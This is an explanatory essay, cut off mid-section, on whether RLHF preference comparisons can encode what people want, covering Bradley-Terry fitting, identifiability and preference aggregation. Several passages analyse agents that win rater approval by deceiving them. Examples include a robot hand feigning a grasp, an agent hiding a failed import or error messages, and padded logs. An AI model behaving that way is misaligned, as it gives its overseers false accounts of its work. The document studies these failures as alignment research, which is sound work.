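# Whether human preference comparisons can reliably encode what people want an AI system to do

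## How a choice between two answers becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their output. Usually, a rater, paid or unpaid, reads two answers to the same request (the prompt) and picks the better one. Each recorded pick is called a preference comparison. Developers collect many thousands of these comparisons, fit a model that predicts them, and then train a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, to write answers that the first model scores highly.

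Nobody gives the system a written description of a good answer, so these comparisons take its place. Whether they can do so reliably depends on how each one is used to train the model.

### One comparison, from click to trained model

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man wanted tips for his first ever date, a bicycle trip to the beach. One model's summary described a beach date with a girl he had met a few days earlier and included a question about what to bring. Another model wrote that this was his first date, that they would cycle there, and that he felt nervous and excited.

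Suppose a rater reads both summaries and clicks on the second. The researchers wanted summaries that convey the post faithfully to someone who cannot read it, so the rater may have thought the nerves were an important part of the story. Or they may have just liked the tone. The record holds the post, the chosen summary and the rejected one, but not the reason for the choice. Some interfaces also ask how much better the chosen answer is, on a scale of up to eight points, but Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that developers typically reduce the reply to a win or loss before training on it.

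The record then helps to fit a reward model, which takes in a prompt and one answer and puts out a single number, the score. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from a language model that could already summarise, adding a new final layer to produce the number. The link between scores and clicks is the Bradley-Terry model. Under it, the chance that a rater chooses answer A over answer B to prompt x depends only on the difference between their scores r:

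P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(x,A)) / [exp(r(x,A)) + exp(r(x,B))] = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Equal scores predict an even split. A score gap of 1 in A's favor predicts that raters choose A 73% of the time, a gap of 2 predicts 88%, and 3 predicts 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

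Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded clicks as probable as possible, or equivalently minimising the negative log-likelihood:

loss = − average of log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

If the reward model already scored the second beach summary 1 point above the other, the rater's choice of the second adds −log 0.73, or about 0.31, to the loss. Choosing the other summary would have added 1.31 and produced a correction to the scores almost three times as large. The size of the correction equals the probability the model gave to the choice the rater didn't make, which is 0.27 for the expected choice and 0.73 for the surprising one.

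Only differences between scores affect the loss. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predictions nor the policy that training would ideally reach. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves this. So a score has no natural zero, and a high score does not mean that an answer is good. Both answers in a pair may be wrong, in which case the chosen one is only less wrong than the other.

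Fitting the model also converts how often raters prefer an answer into a gap between the two answers' scores. If 73 of every 100 choices favour A, the best-fitting gap is 1, whether every rater wavers or 73 raters are certain of A and the other 27 are certain of B. People make mistakes even when one option is obviously better, but under the unmodified curve the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a rater responds at random.

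The last step trains the language model itself, which researchers call the policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. The policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No rater reads these answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had raters' rankings for about 33,000 prompts when they built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and then trained the policy on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The click on the beach summary therefore affects the policy indirectly, by slightly changing the scores the reward model gives these new answers.

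Without a constraint, the policy would drift towards whatever text scores highest, so developers subtract a penalty for the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. The policy is then trained to maximise average reward − (1/λ) × KL, where λ is the optimisation pressure. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its answers close to the text on which the reward model was trained. Stiennon and colleagues tested a range of penalty strengths and found that as the penalty weakened, raters liked the summaries more at first and then less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

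Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They showed that, for the best policy under the penalised objective, each answer's score equals 1/λ times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, plus a constant for each prompt. Developers can therefore put that expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the policy directly on the comparisons.

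In best-of-N, the system draws N answers to a prompt and returns the one that the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy. A larger N selects more strongly for high reward-model scores, much as a larger λ does.

### Why developers turned to comparisons

The obvious alternative to collecting comparisons is to write the goal down. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward has to be a formula over its sensor readings, and any simple formula is likely to reward behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the person. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects cases where this happened, including game-playing systems that accumulated intermediate points without reaching the goal, or quit early to avoid losing points.

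Another option is to show the system what to do. But a person must then be able to do the task, a system that learns from demonstrations struggles to outperform its teacher, and, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, people often do not behave the way they would want a machine to behave. To make a comparison, a person only has to recognise the better attempt. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips in less than an hour, using 900 comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, so the judges were the same people who had set the goal.

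Christiano and colleagues report that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, though they give no figures. They also tested how well a system learns from each kind of feedback. Comparisons worked much better on simulated robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely, but neither format was consistently better on Atari video games. The feedback in that test came from a program that knew the true reward, so the test doesn't measure how consistent people are.

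The statistics are much older than RLHF. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that each thing a person judges leaves an impression that varies from occasion to occasion, and that the distance between two things on a mental scale can be inferred from how often people put one above the other. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula now named after them. All three used the scale only to summarise judgements that people had already made, whereas RLHF trains a system to produce new answers that score high on it.

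Kaufmann and colleagues report that two groups independently brought pairwise preferences into reinforcement learning in 2011, before the name RLHF existed. Christiano and colleagues extended the idea to deep neural networks in 2017. Stiennon and colleagues then applied it to summaries. Raters preferred the summaries of their model with 1.3 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times larger that had learned only from examples. Ouyang and colleagues later applied the method to requests of almost any kind. They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers at a time; a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. Raters preferred the smallest of the resulting InstructGPT models, with 1.3 billion parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion.

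That last result did much to establish the method, but it also rests on preference comparisons, in which raters favoured a model trained on raters' choices. Ouyang and colleagues checked it in two ways. Raters who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, so the model had not simply learned the quirks of its forty contractors. The second check is more telling because it measures something other than approval. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

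### What comparisons are for in 2026

Developers now reward correctness directly when a program can check the answer, as with a sum or code that has to pass tests, and they use comparisons for much of the rest. In *Lecture 8* of a course based on his book, Lambert says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, such as when judging which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder. Companies also use comparisons to rank finished models against each other, and this ranking has become a business in its own right.

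Some comparisons are now made in the same format without a human rater. In mathematics, a program can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one and mark the first as chosen. An AI system can also do the choosing. For *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), researchers gave a model several candidate answers and the written principles of the AI company Anthropic, then asked it which answer was best by those principles. The principles are set out in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which, according to its preface, plays a crucial role in Anthropic's training.

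*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes human feedback as still central to the later stages of training, alongside synthetic data that developers generate from written specifications. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), most providers depend heavily on RLHF, some use DPO, and they disclose little about the process. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI comparisons in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with its full human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Outsiders who want to know how well the method works mostly have to study public datasets or train their own models.

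### What a click has to carry

A measurement can be unreliable or invalid. It is reliable to the extent that repeating it gives the same result, for example when the same rater sees the same pair a week later, and valid to the extent that it captures what the researchers want it to capture. More data mainly improves reliability, because random errors average out over many comparisons. An error that most raters share remains in the scores as if it were a preference.

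An earlier OpenAI project on summaries had a validity problem. Stiennon and colleagues report that its raters thought the resulting summaries were good while its researchers thought they were fairly poor, because the two groups had different ideas of quality. For their own project, Stiennon and colleagues wrote detailed instructions, answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, and kept checking how often raters agreed with them. This brought the raters' choices closer to the researchers' idea of a good summary, but agreement rates cannot show whether that idea was the right one.

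For comparisons to work as a specification of what people want, four conditions have to hold.

1. The person has a preference. Someone with no view may click anyway, which survey researchers call a non-attitude, or may form a view on the spot under the influence of wording and layout, which is a constructed preference. Lambert reproduces a pair of ChatGPT answers that he was once asked to choose between, and they are very close in content. Christiano and colleagues let raters mark two clips as equally good, which counted as half a win for each, or as impossible to compare, which removed the pair from the data. A scale with no midpoint forces a direction.

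2. The person can see what matters in the answers. The standard robotics tasks that Christiano and colleagues used penalise large motor forces. Force does not show up in a video clip, so they dropped the penalty from the tasks. On the Atari game Qbert their system never got past the first level with human feedback, and they suspect that short clips of that game are simply confusing to watch.

3. The click reports the preference. Raters follow instructions, and often judge answers to somebody else's question. Ouyang and colleagues asked theirs to infer what the user had meant, and acknowledge that the guess could differ from the user's actual intention. They also put helpfulness first during training, but told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, since those were what the team really cared about. The same rater, with the same opinions, could properly click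 one way in the first phase and the other way in the second.

4. Pooling many clicks recovers something worth pursuing. Ouyang and colleagues are explicit that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and themselves, and not to human values in some broader sense. A faithful pool can also hold the wrong kind of preference: Sharma and colleagues observe that most preference datasets capture what people like in the short term, which may part ways with their long-term interests.

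### An early catalogue of doubts

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) surveys many of these worries, which researchers had previously raised one at a time. It sorts the problems by stage (the feedback, the reward model, the policy) and by whether they are tractable or fundamental. Tractable problems could reasonably be addressed by better practice within RLHF, while overcoming fundamental ones would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF.

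Careless mistakes, unrepresentative raters and a restricted view of the scene all count as tractable problems. The cited example of a restricted view is a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. Raters watched a flat image, and the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same as reaching for it. A second camera might have fixed this.

The problems on the fundamental list are more worrying. People judge difficult work poorly even with plenty of time. They can also be misled, and because the reward model learns from approval rather than benefit, training will favour misleading answers wherever these win approval. A single score per answer cannot represent people who disagree. Nor does a comparison record how much better the preferred answer is. Casper and colleagues give an example in which answers of type A are always worth 1 to the rater. Answers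 of type B are worth 10, but the rater recognises this only 40% of the time and otherwise values them at 0. The rater therefore prefers A in 60% of comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry fit scores A about 0.4 higher than B. Training then favours A, although B's average value is 4 even by the rater's faulty judgements.

Developers usually test a reward model by training a policy on it and asking people whether they like the results. The test relies on the same signal as the training data, human preference, so a mistake in the data is likely to recur in the test.

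*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the problems with RLHF into "tractable" and "fundamental" ones. Which problems count as fundamental depends on where one draws the boundary of RLHF, and the survey acknowledges that the distinction is soft. The labels also don't indicate how serious a problem is. A fundamental problem may be small even though better practice can't remove it entirely, and a tractable one may cause most of the harm if nobody fixes it. Much of the survey's evidence comes from robots, games and language models that are now old, and the survey notes that many of the problems affect machine learning in general. It makes the fairly moderate recommendation to use RLHF as one of several safety measures that fail in different ways.

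The usual formal account of RLHF assumes a person whose desires are consistent with some reward function. Casper and colleagues doubt that this is true of actual people, whose preferences depend on context and change over time. If they are right, this comes before the others on their list of fundamental problems, because it exists before anyone has chosen between two answers.

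## What comparisons can reveal about one person's goals

Suppose that, despite Casper and colleagues' doubt, a person does have a utility for every possible answer and will make as many comparisons as anyone asks for. A utility here is a number for how good the answer is by that person's own standards. Could developers then work out the utilities from the person's choices? Researchers treat this as a question of identifiability. Data identify a person's goals, for the purpose of training, if every set of utilities that fits the data would lead to the same best policy.

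### Why mistakes help

Take a rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(β(u(A) − u(B)))

Here u is utility and β is choice sharpness, the degree to which the person's choices follow differences in utility. With β near 0 the rater clicks almost at random, and with a very large β the rater almost always picks the better answer. Because σ always rises, each win rate corresponds to exactly one gap in utility, so the formula also works backwards:

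u(A) − u(B) = (1/β) × log[p / (1 − p)]

where p is the share of comparisons that A wins. Repeating the calculation for other pairs gives all the gaps, and the gaps give every utility up to one added constant. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved this for tasks with many steps. That constant doesn't affect which policy is best, so, as Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, comparisons of this kind settle the best policy completely.

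The assumptions are strong. Win rates must follow this exact curve, with the same β for every pair. The rater must see everything that affects utility, and the comparisons must be unlimited in number and cover all possible behaviour. If β is unknown, the comparisons determine the utility gaps only up to a common multiplier, which doesn't change how policies rank by average utility.

Even error-free comparisons between finished answers can fail to show which policy a person would want, no matter how many are collected. Suppose three answers are useless, decent and excellent. Utilities of (0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 100) put them in the same order, so a rater would make the same choices under either. One policy always gives the decent answer, and another gives the excellent answer 40% of the time and the useless one otherwise. The steady policy averages 1 under both sets of utilities, while the erratic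 policy averages 0.8 under the first and 40 under the second. The person would therefore want the steady policy under the first set and the erratic one under the second.

A perfect rater therefore reveals less than a fallible one. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free comparisons determine only the order of outcomes, and that in some environments this leaves open any change to the rewards that preserves their order and keeps zero at zero. They also describe how to fix this by asking people to choose between gambles. A person who assigns utilities of 0, 1 and 2 to a useless, a decent and an excellent answer would give up the decent answer for a gamble between the other two if the chance of the excellent one was above 50%. If the utilities were 0, 1 and 100, any chance above 1% would be enough. For someone who maximises expected utility, choices like these determine the utilities up to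 an added constant and a positive multiplier. Ordinary RLHF comparisons show two finished answers and no gambles.

The order of the answers would be enough if a policy could always produce the best one. Real policies have limited ability, and the KL penalty restricts them further, so training has to give up quality on some prompts to gain it on others. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove an impossibility theorem about such trade-offs. Suppose one model answers a medical prompt better and another answers a cookery prompt better. Two developers could agree on the better answer to each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparisons would be identical, so any procedure that uses only the comparisons must pick the same model for both, and that model will be wrong for one of them.

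The theorem assumes that the data record only which answer won. It also assumes that each developer's preferences over models are complete (they can compare any two), transitive (if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C), continuous (no model is infinitely better than another) and independent (mixing the same third model into both options doesn't reverse the choice). The theorem rules out a procedure that works for every possible preference, but the typical loss could still be small. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) examines how large that loss can get when many people with different utilities supply the comparisons.

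Trade-offs of this kind occur in training. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. A higher loss means the model fits the recorded choice less well, but its answer may not be worse.

### Hard to judge or nearly equal in value

The Bradley-Terry model gets around the impossibility theorem by inferring strength of preference from the error rate. But raters split their votes for at least two reasons. The answers may be close in value, or the difference may be large but hard to see. In both cases, the model infers that the answers are close in value.

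Suppose an answer with a spelling mistake loses to the corrected version in 99 of 100 comparisons, which gives a fitted gap of 4.6. A medical answer with a wrong dose that only a specialist would notice loses to the correct answer in 55 of 100, which gives a fitted gap of 0.2. The fitted model therefore gives the spelling mistake about 23 times as much weight as the wrong dose. In the formula, β is lower for the medical pair, but the win rate reveals only β multiplied by the actual gap.

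Whitfill and Slocum give the example of an obvious spelling error and obviously dangerous medical advice. Both are easy to spot, so each loses nearly every comparison, and the model gives them about the same importance. They add that real datasets usually hold only one comparison per pair, which is too few to calculate a win rate. A reward model can partly make up for this by pooling similar pairs, but the strength of preference it infers then depends on which pairs it treats as similar.

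One study measured the strength of preferences more directly by asking five raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, for over 25,000 pairs. In a separate test, raters chose between two whole models that differed on only three prompts. DPO trained on plain choices favoured the preferred model in 83% of 401 trials, and a version trained on the stated payments did so in 90%. In the 48 trials where the two methods disagreed, the payments pointed to the preferred model 92% of the time and the plain choices 33%. Plain comparisons were therefore usually enough to identify the preferred model, at least with so few prompts to weigh against each other. The payments were hypothetical, and people may not actually pay what they say they would.

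Whitfill and Slocum also observe that the payments cluster more tightly than a logistic distribution would, and take this as evidence against Bradley-Terry. This argument is weaker, because the model restricts how choices vary for a given pair but doesn't predict how the gaps are spread across different pairs.

### When ambiguity is harmless

When several reward functions fit the same data, Skalse and colleagues consider the ambiguity harmless for a given use if all of those functions would give the same result.

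Some ambiguity about the reward is harmless. In a task with many steps, a designer can add a reward when a robot moves towards the goal and subtract the same amount when it moves away. Formally, the new reward for going from situation s to situation s′ is R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where R is the old reward, Φ assigns a number to each situation, and γ is the discount on later rewards. This changes when the robot collects its reward but not which route is best. Comparisons of complete runs from the same starting point cannot distinguish the old reward from the new one, but finding the best route doesn't require distinguishing them.

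Comparisons also do not determine the reward for events that cannot happen during training. This does no harm until the system moves to a setting where they can. For instance, if raters only compared answers from an assistant without email access, their choices would not constrain the fitted reward for sending an email.

Most of the kinds of data Skalse and colleagues studied are enough to find the best policy in the environment the data came from. Error-free comparisons are the notable exception, because they give only the order of a person's preferences, which is not enough when actions have uncertain results. The analysis assumes a finite number of situations and actions, infinite data, and people who choose exactly as the learning algorithm supposes. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the last assumption is unlikely to hold perfectly.

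### Raters who choose by another rule

Christiano and colleagues' algorithm was based on the assumption that raters comparing clips of a robot added up the reward within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this sum the partial return and doubt that people judge by it. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends before the car hits it. In the second, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape lowers the second clip's reward, so the first has the higher partial return, but most people would presumably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available ones.

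What comparisons can identify depends on the rule the rater uses to choose between clips. If every pair of clips of a given length appears infinitely often, and the rater picks the clip with less regret more than half the time, the comparisons identify the best policies, whatever the exact shape of the error curve. Knox and colleagues prove that this can fail when raters judge by partial return. If such raters make no errors, their comparisons don't identify the best policies in some environments. Even if they make errors, adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change their choices between equally long clips. Yet in a task that ends when the system reaches a goal, changing the reward from −1 to +1 per step makes the system avoid the goal instead of hurrying to it.

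To see whether people judge routes by regret or by partial return, researchers taught 50 online participants the payoffs of a game about a delivery van and collected 1,812 preferences between short routes. The regret model predicted the choices modestly better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choice a person actually made. Given enough of the data, both models led to near-optimal driving.

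Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) found in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that assuming the wrong rule for how raters judge does less harm to training than one would expect. If raters judge by regret, the fitted scores measure how much worse each action is than the best one available. Using these scores as rewards still yields the best policy, provided that the best action in every situation scores exactly zero. Scores learned from data are not exactly zero for the best actions, and this error can lead a system to end a task too early or never end it.

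For a chatbot that gives a single answer, both rules lead to the same training procedure. They differ in longer conversations, where developers typically score each answer as if nothing came after it. This is hard to justify if the score covers only the immediate result, but it makes sense if raters already consider where an answer will lead. However, the evidence that people do this comes from the van game, not from conversations.

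Developers can also partly control which rule people use to compare options. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people to judge by either partial return or regret, and found that their choices moved towards the rule they were taught. When the participants then judged a new game, the training in partial return carried over but the training in regret did not, possibly because regret is tiring to work out.

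### Goals or errors?

All of these results assume a particular rule for how utilities turn into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without assuming such a rule. They model a person as a reward function, which represents the person's goals, and a planner, which turns those goals into behaviour, biases included. The observer sees only the behaviour. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that produces the behaviour regardless of the reward function.

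Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't settle what the person wants, since the simplest explanations include absurd ones, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite that is about equally simple, in which the person wants the reverse and reliably does the wrong thing. For example, a rater who keeps picking the polite answer may like politeness, or may dislike it and pick the wrong answer by mistake every time. The Bradley-Terry formula has the same symmetry, because reversing the sign of β and of every utility leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged.

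Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the person's behaviour perfectly, that the behaviour is deterministic, and that simplicity is measured by the length of a computer program in a language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They also argue, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones.

RLHF rules out the mirror image, in which raters consistently choose what they don't want, by assuming that β is positive. This seems reasonable because raters click to answer a question they have understood, so their clicks are closer to testimony than to behaviour that an observer must interpret unaided. Armstrong and Mindermann recommend adding such assumptions, which they call normative, and note that people must share some of them, since they often agree about what others want.

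But a positive β rules out only the most extreme error. Suppose a rater regularly favours longer answers. She may value detail, or she may mistake length for care. Her comparisons fit both explanations equally well. Standard RLHF assumes she values detail, because it cannot represent a mistake that always goes in the same direction.

### A tidy report with a failed step behind it

Raters may also choose sensibly given what they see and still reward the wrong thing. Suppose an AI agent is compiling a sales report and one of its data imports fails. It can mention the failure and deliver an incomplete but usable report, worth 3 to the user, or omit the failure and deliver a tidy report with wrong figures, worth 0. A tidy report with every import successful would be worth 10. The rater sees only the reports.

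If the rater thinks that 80% of tidy reports are sound, a tidy report has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, while the honest report is worth 3. With β = 1, the rater picks the tidy report more than 99% of the time, even though it is actually worth 3 less than the honest one. The rater would pick the honest report more often than not if they believed that fewer than 30% of tidy reports were sound.

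Lang and colleagues analyse this situation in general, using the example of an agent that hides error messages while installing software. They keep the Bradley-Terry curve but replace the true value of each outcome with the value the rater expects, given what is visible. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF then favours the policy whose results look best to the rater. They prove that if this policy is worse than the truly best one, it must do at least one of two things. It makes raters overestimate its results more than the best policy does, which they call deceptive inflation, or it gives up some true value to make a good impression, which they call overjustification. An agent that fills its logs with needless detail to prove that it did the work is an example of overjustification. Neither term implies that the system intends to deceive.

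These results assume a single rater with fixed goals and beliefs, and a visible record fully determined by what happened. Lang and colleagues regard this rater as an optimistic case because real people make other errors too. The problem would disappear if a rater knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, which no rater does.

A more practical remedy is for developers to model what raters believe and correct for it. Lang and colleagues prove that if developers know these beliefs, the comparisons sometimes identify the true values up to a constant. In other cases, the remaining ambiguity can be large enough to permit arbitrarily bad policies. When possible, a simpler fix is to show the rater more, as a second camera might have done for Casper and colleagues' robot hand. Whether trained chatbots become better at misleading evaluators is an empirical question.

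### Choices that run in a circle

Giving each answer a single score also requires that a person's choices contain no cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, restates a theorem from measurement theory that someone's choices can be represented on a scale exactly when they are complete and transitive. For a finite set of options, each option's score can be the number of others it beats.

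Suppose instead that a rater prefers A to B in 60% of comparisons, B to C in 60%, and C to A in 60%. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are all equal, so the model predicts an even split for every pair. It represents the rater as indifferent, even though the rater leans one way on every pair.

The classic evidence that people's preferences can run in a circle comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Tversky used five gambles in which the prize fell from $5 to $4 as the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Many participants chose the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, where the chances looked almost the same, but chose the safer gamble when comparing the two extremes, where the difference in chances was obvious. Tversky had selected participants who seemed likely to show this pattern, so the experiment shows that circular preferences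 can occur but doesn't measure how common they are.

The best reply is that a person may have a transitive ranking at every moment, but not always the same one. Any single ranking can satisfy at most two of "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so if the person only switches between rankings, the three win rates cannot add up to more than 200%. Switching could therefore explain three rates of 60%, but not three of 70%. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) reran Tversky's gambles in *Transitivity of Preferences* and found that most participants' choices were consistent with changing but transitive preferences. This is a good defence of the participants' rationality, but it helps the Bradley-Terry model less, because the model still scores A, B and C as tied when all three rates are 60%.

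Amidei gives a more ordinary reason why someone's preferences between texts can be circular. A rater might prefer sentence A to B and B to C for their grammar, but then prefer C to A because it reads more smoothly. Keeping to one criterion would prevent this, but Amidei concedes that interpretations of general criteria, such as overall quality, can shift. People who rate chatbot responses often have to use criteria just as general.

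### Whether preferences are the right target

Economists usually justify a single utility scale with a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It shows that if a person's preferences over gambles are complete, transitive, continuous and independent, the person chooses as if maximising the average value of one utility function. Lambert argues that essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences drift, depend on framing, and have too many dimensions for a single number to represent. He also cites the economists Amartya Sen, who argued in 1973 that a choice is not the same thing as a preference, and Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1984 that people have preferences about their own preferences, as when a smoker wishes not to want cigarettes.

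In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) go further and argue that preferences are the wrong target even if researchers could measure them perfectly. A preference ranks options but leaves out the reasons, such as one answer being kinder or more honest. Some values may also have no common scale for weighing them against each other. Expected utility theory requires preferences to be consistent but doesn't rule out any as unacceptable, so a system could meet that requirement while satisfying a cruel preference. They propose that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

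A defender of comparisons can accept much of this. Somebody still has to apply a standard to particular answers, and people can do that by picking which of two answers meets it better. Ouyang and colleagues' raters worked roughly this way when they judged answers for truthfulness and harmlessness under written instructions. On this view, a comparison is evidence about whether an answer meets a standard, and its usefulness doesn't depend on the rater having a consistent utility function. A defender who argues this way does give up the idea that comparisons can specify the goal by themselves, because someone has to write the standard first.

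## What pooled comparisons from many people stand for

Developers generally train a chatbot on comparisons pooled from many raters. They fit a reward model that gives each answer a single score, usually without data on which rater made each choice. Even if every rater has a consistent utility function, different raters may want different things, and the score then represents some mixture of what they want.

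Suppose a chatbot can give answer A or answer B to a prompt. Sixty percent of its users value A at 0.5 and B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 0.9. If everyone chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model with β = 5, users in the larger group pick A 92% of the time, and users in the smaller group pick B 99% of the time. Across all comparisons, A wins 0.6 × 0.92 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 56%, so the reward model scores A 0.24 higher than B. But A's average utility is only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, while B's is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, or 1.2 times as high.

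The smaller group has almost twice as much at stake, but its choices barely reflect this. People already choose their favourite 92% of the time when the gap is 0.5, so a gap of 0.9 only raises that to 99%. Collecting more data would only give a more precise estimate of the 56% of pooled comparisons that favour A. The resulting harm depends on the optimisation pressure, λ. A policy that initially gives each answer half the time would give A 56% of the time at λ = 1 and 91% of the time at λ = 10.

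### An accidental voting rule

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but never reaches the reward model. The rater's identity is one example. Others are the instructions the rater was following and the rater's passing errors of judgement. They proved that a reward model fitted to such data ranks answers by their Borda count, named after a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda put forward in the 18th century. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another answer from the pool:

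Borda(y) = average over y′ of P(y chosen over y′)

At the best fit, the reward model's predicted average win rate for each answer equals the actual one, since otherwise raising or lowering that answer's score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted average win rate, so the scores rank answers in the order of their actual average win rates. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn answers and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

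If people make no errors, an answer's Borda count is the share of the other answers that each person likes less, averaged across people. It ignores how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training on pooled comparisons would make the chatbot mention the grant less, which would spare the majority a small nuisance but leave poorer students without information they badly need.

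Disagreement doesn't always have this effect. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the scores rank answers by average utility if people's departures from the average follow the same random pattern for every answer. The ranking can depart from average utility when some answers divide people more than others.

A public dataset from Anthropic provided a practical case. Raters had judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The researchers trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on harmlessness scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 4% of these prompts, the model trained on helpfulness did so for 52%, and the combined model for 25%. The combined model was trained without any indication of which instructions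 lay behind each choice, so its scores were a compromise that matched neither set of instructions.

Borda counts also depend on which other answers are in the pool. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red above green and green above blue, and three people rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, which makes it the Condorcet winner, the option that wins every head-to-head vote. But red has 7 pairwise wins to blue's 6 and green's 2, so RLHF would favour red, although it would favour blue if green were removed.

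Favouring red isn't obviously a mistake, because red is nobody's last choice and blue is the last choice of two people in five. Green's influence is harder to defend, because everyone ranks green just below red, so it adds almost nothing to the choice. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) call such options clones in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, and point out that chatbots may often produce them, since two responses can easily be close paraphrases. One proposed fix gives an answer less weight the more near-duplicates it has, but someone then has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as duplicates.

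Routine data cleaning can change the voting rule. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, many developers reduce several raters' opinions on a pair to the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. This replaces the Borda count with Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head votes they win. In the example of the five people and their colours, this step alone would change the winner from red to blue.

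### How much average utility can go missing

In the example with answers A and B, choosing A costs users a sixth of the average utility they could have had. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how large such losses can get. In their model, every user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer, and all users share the same β. They measure a training method by its distortion:

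distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility the method reaches

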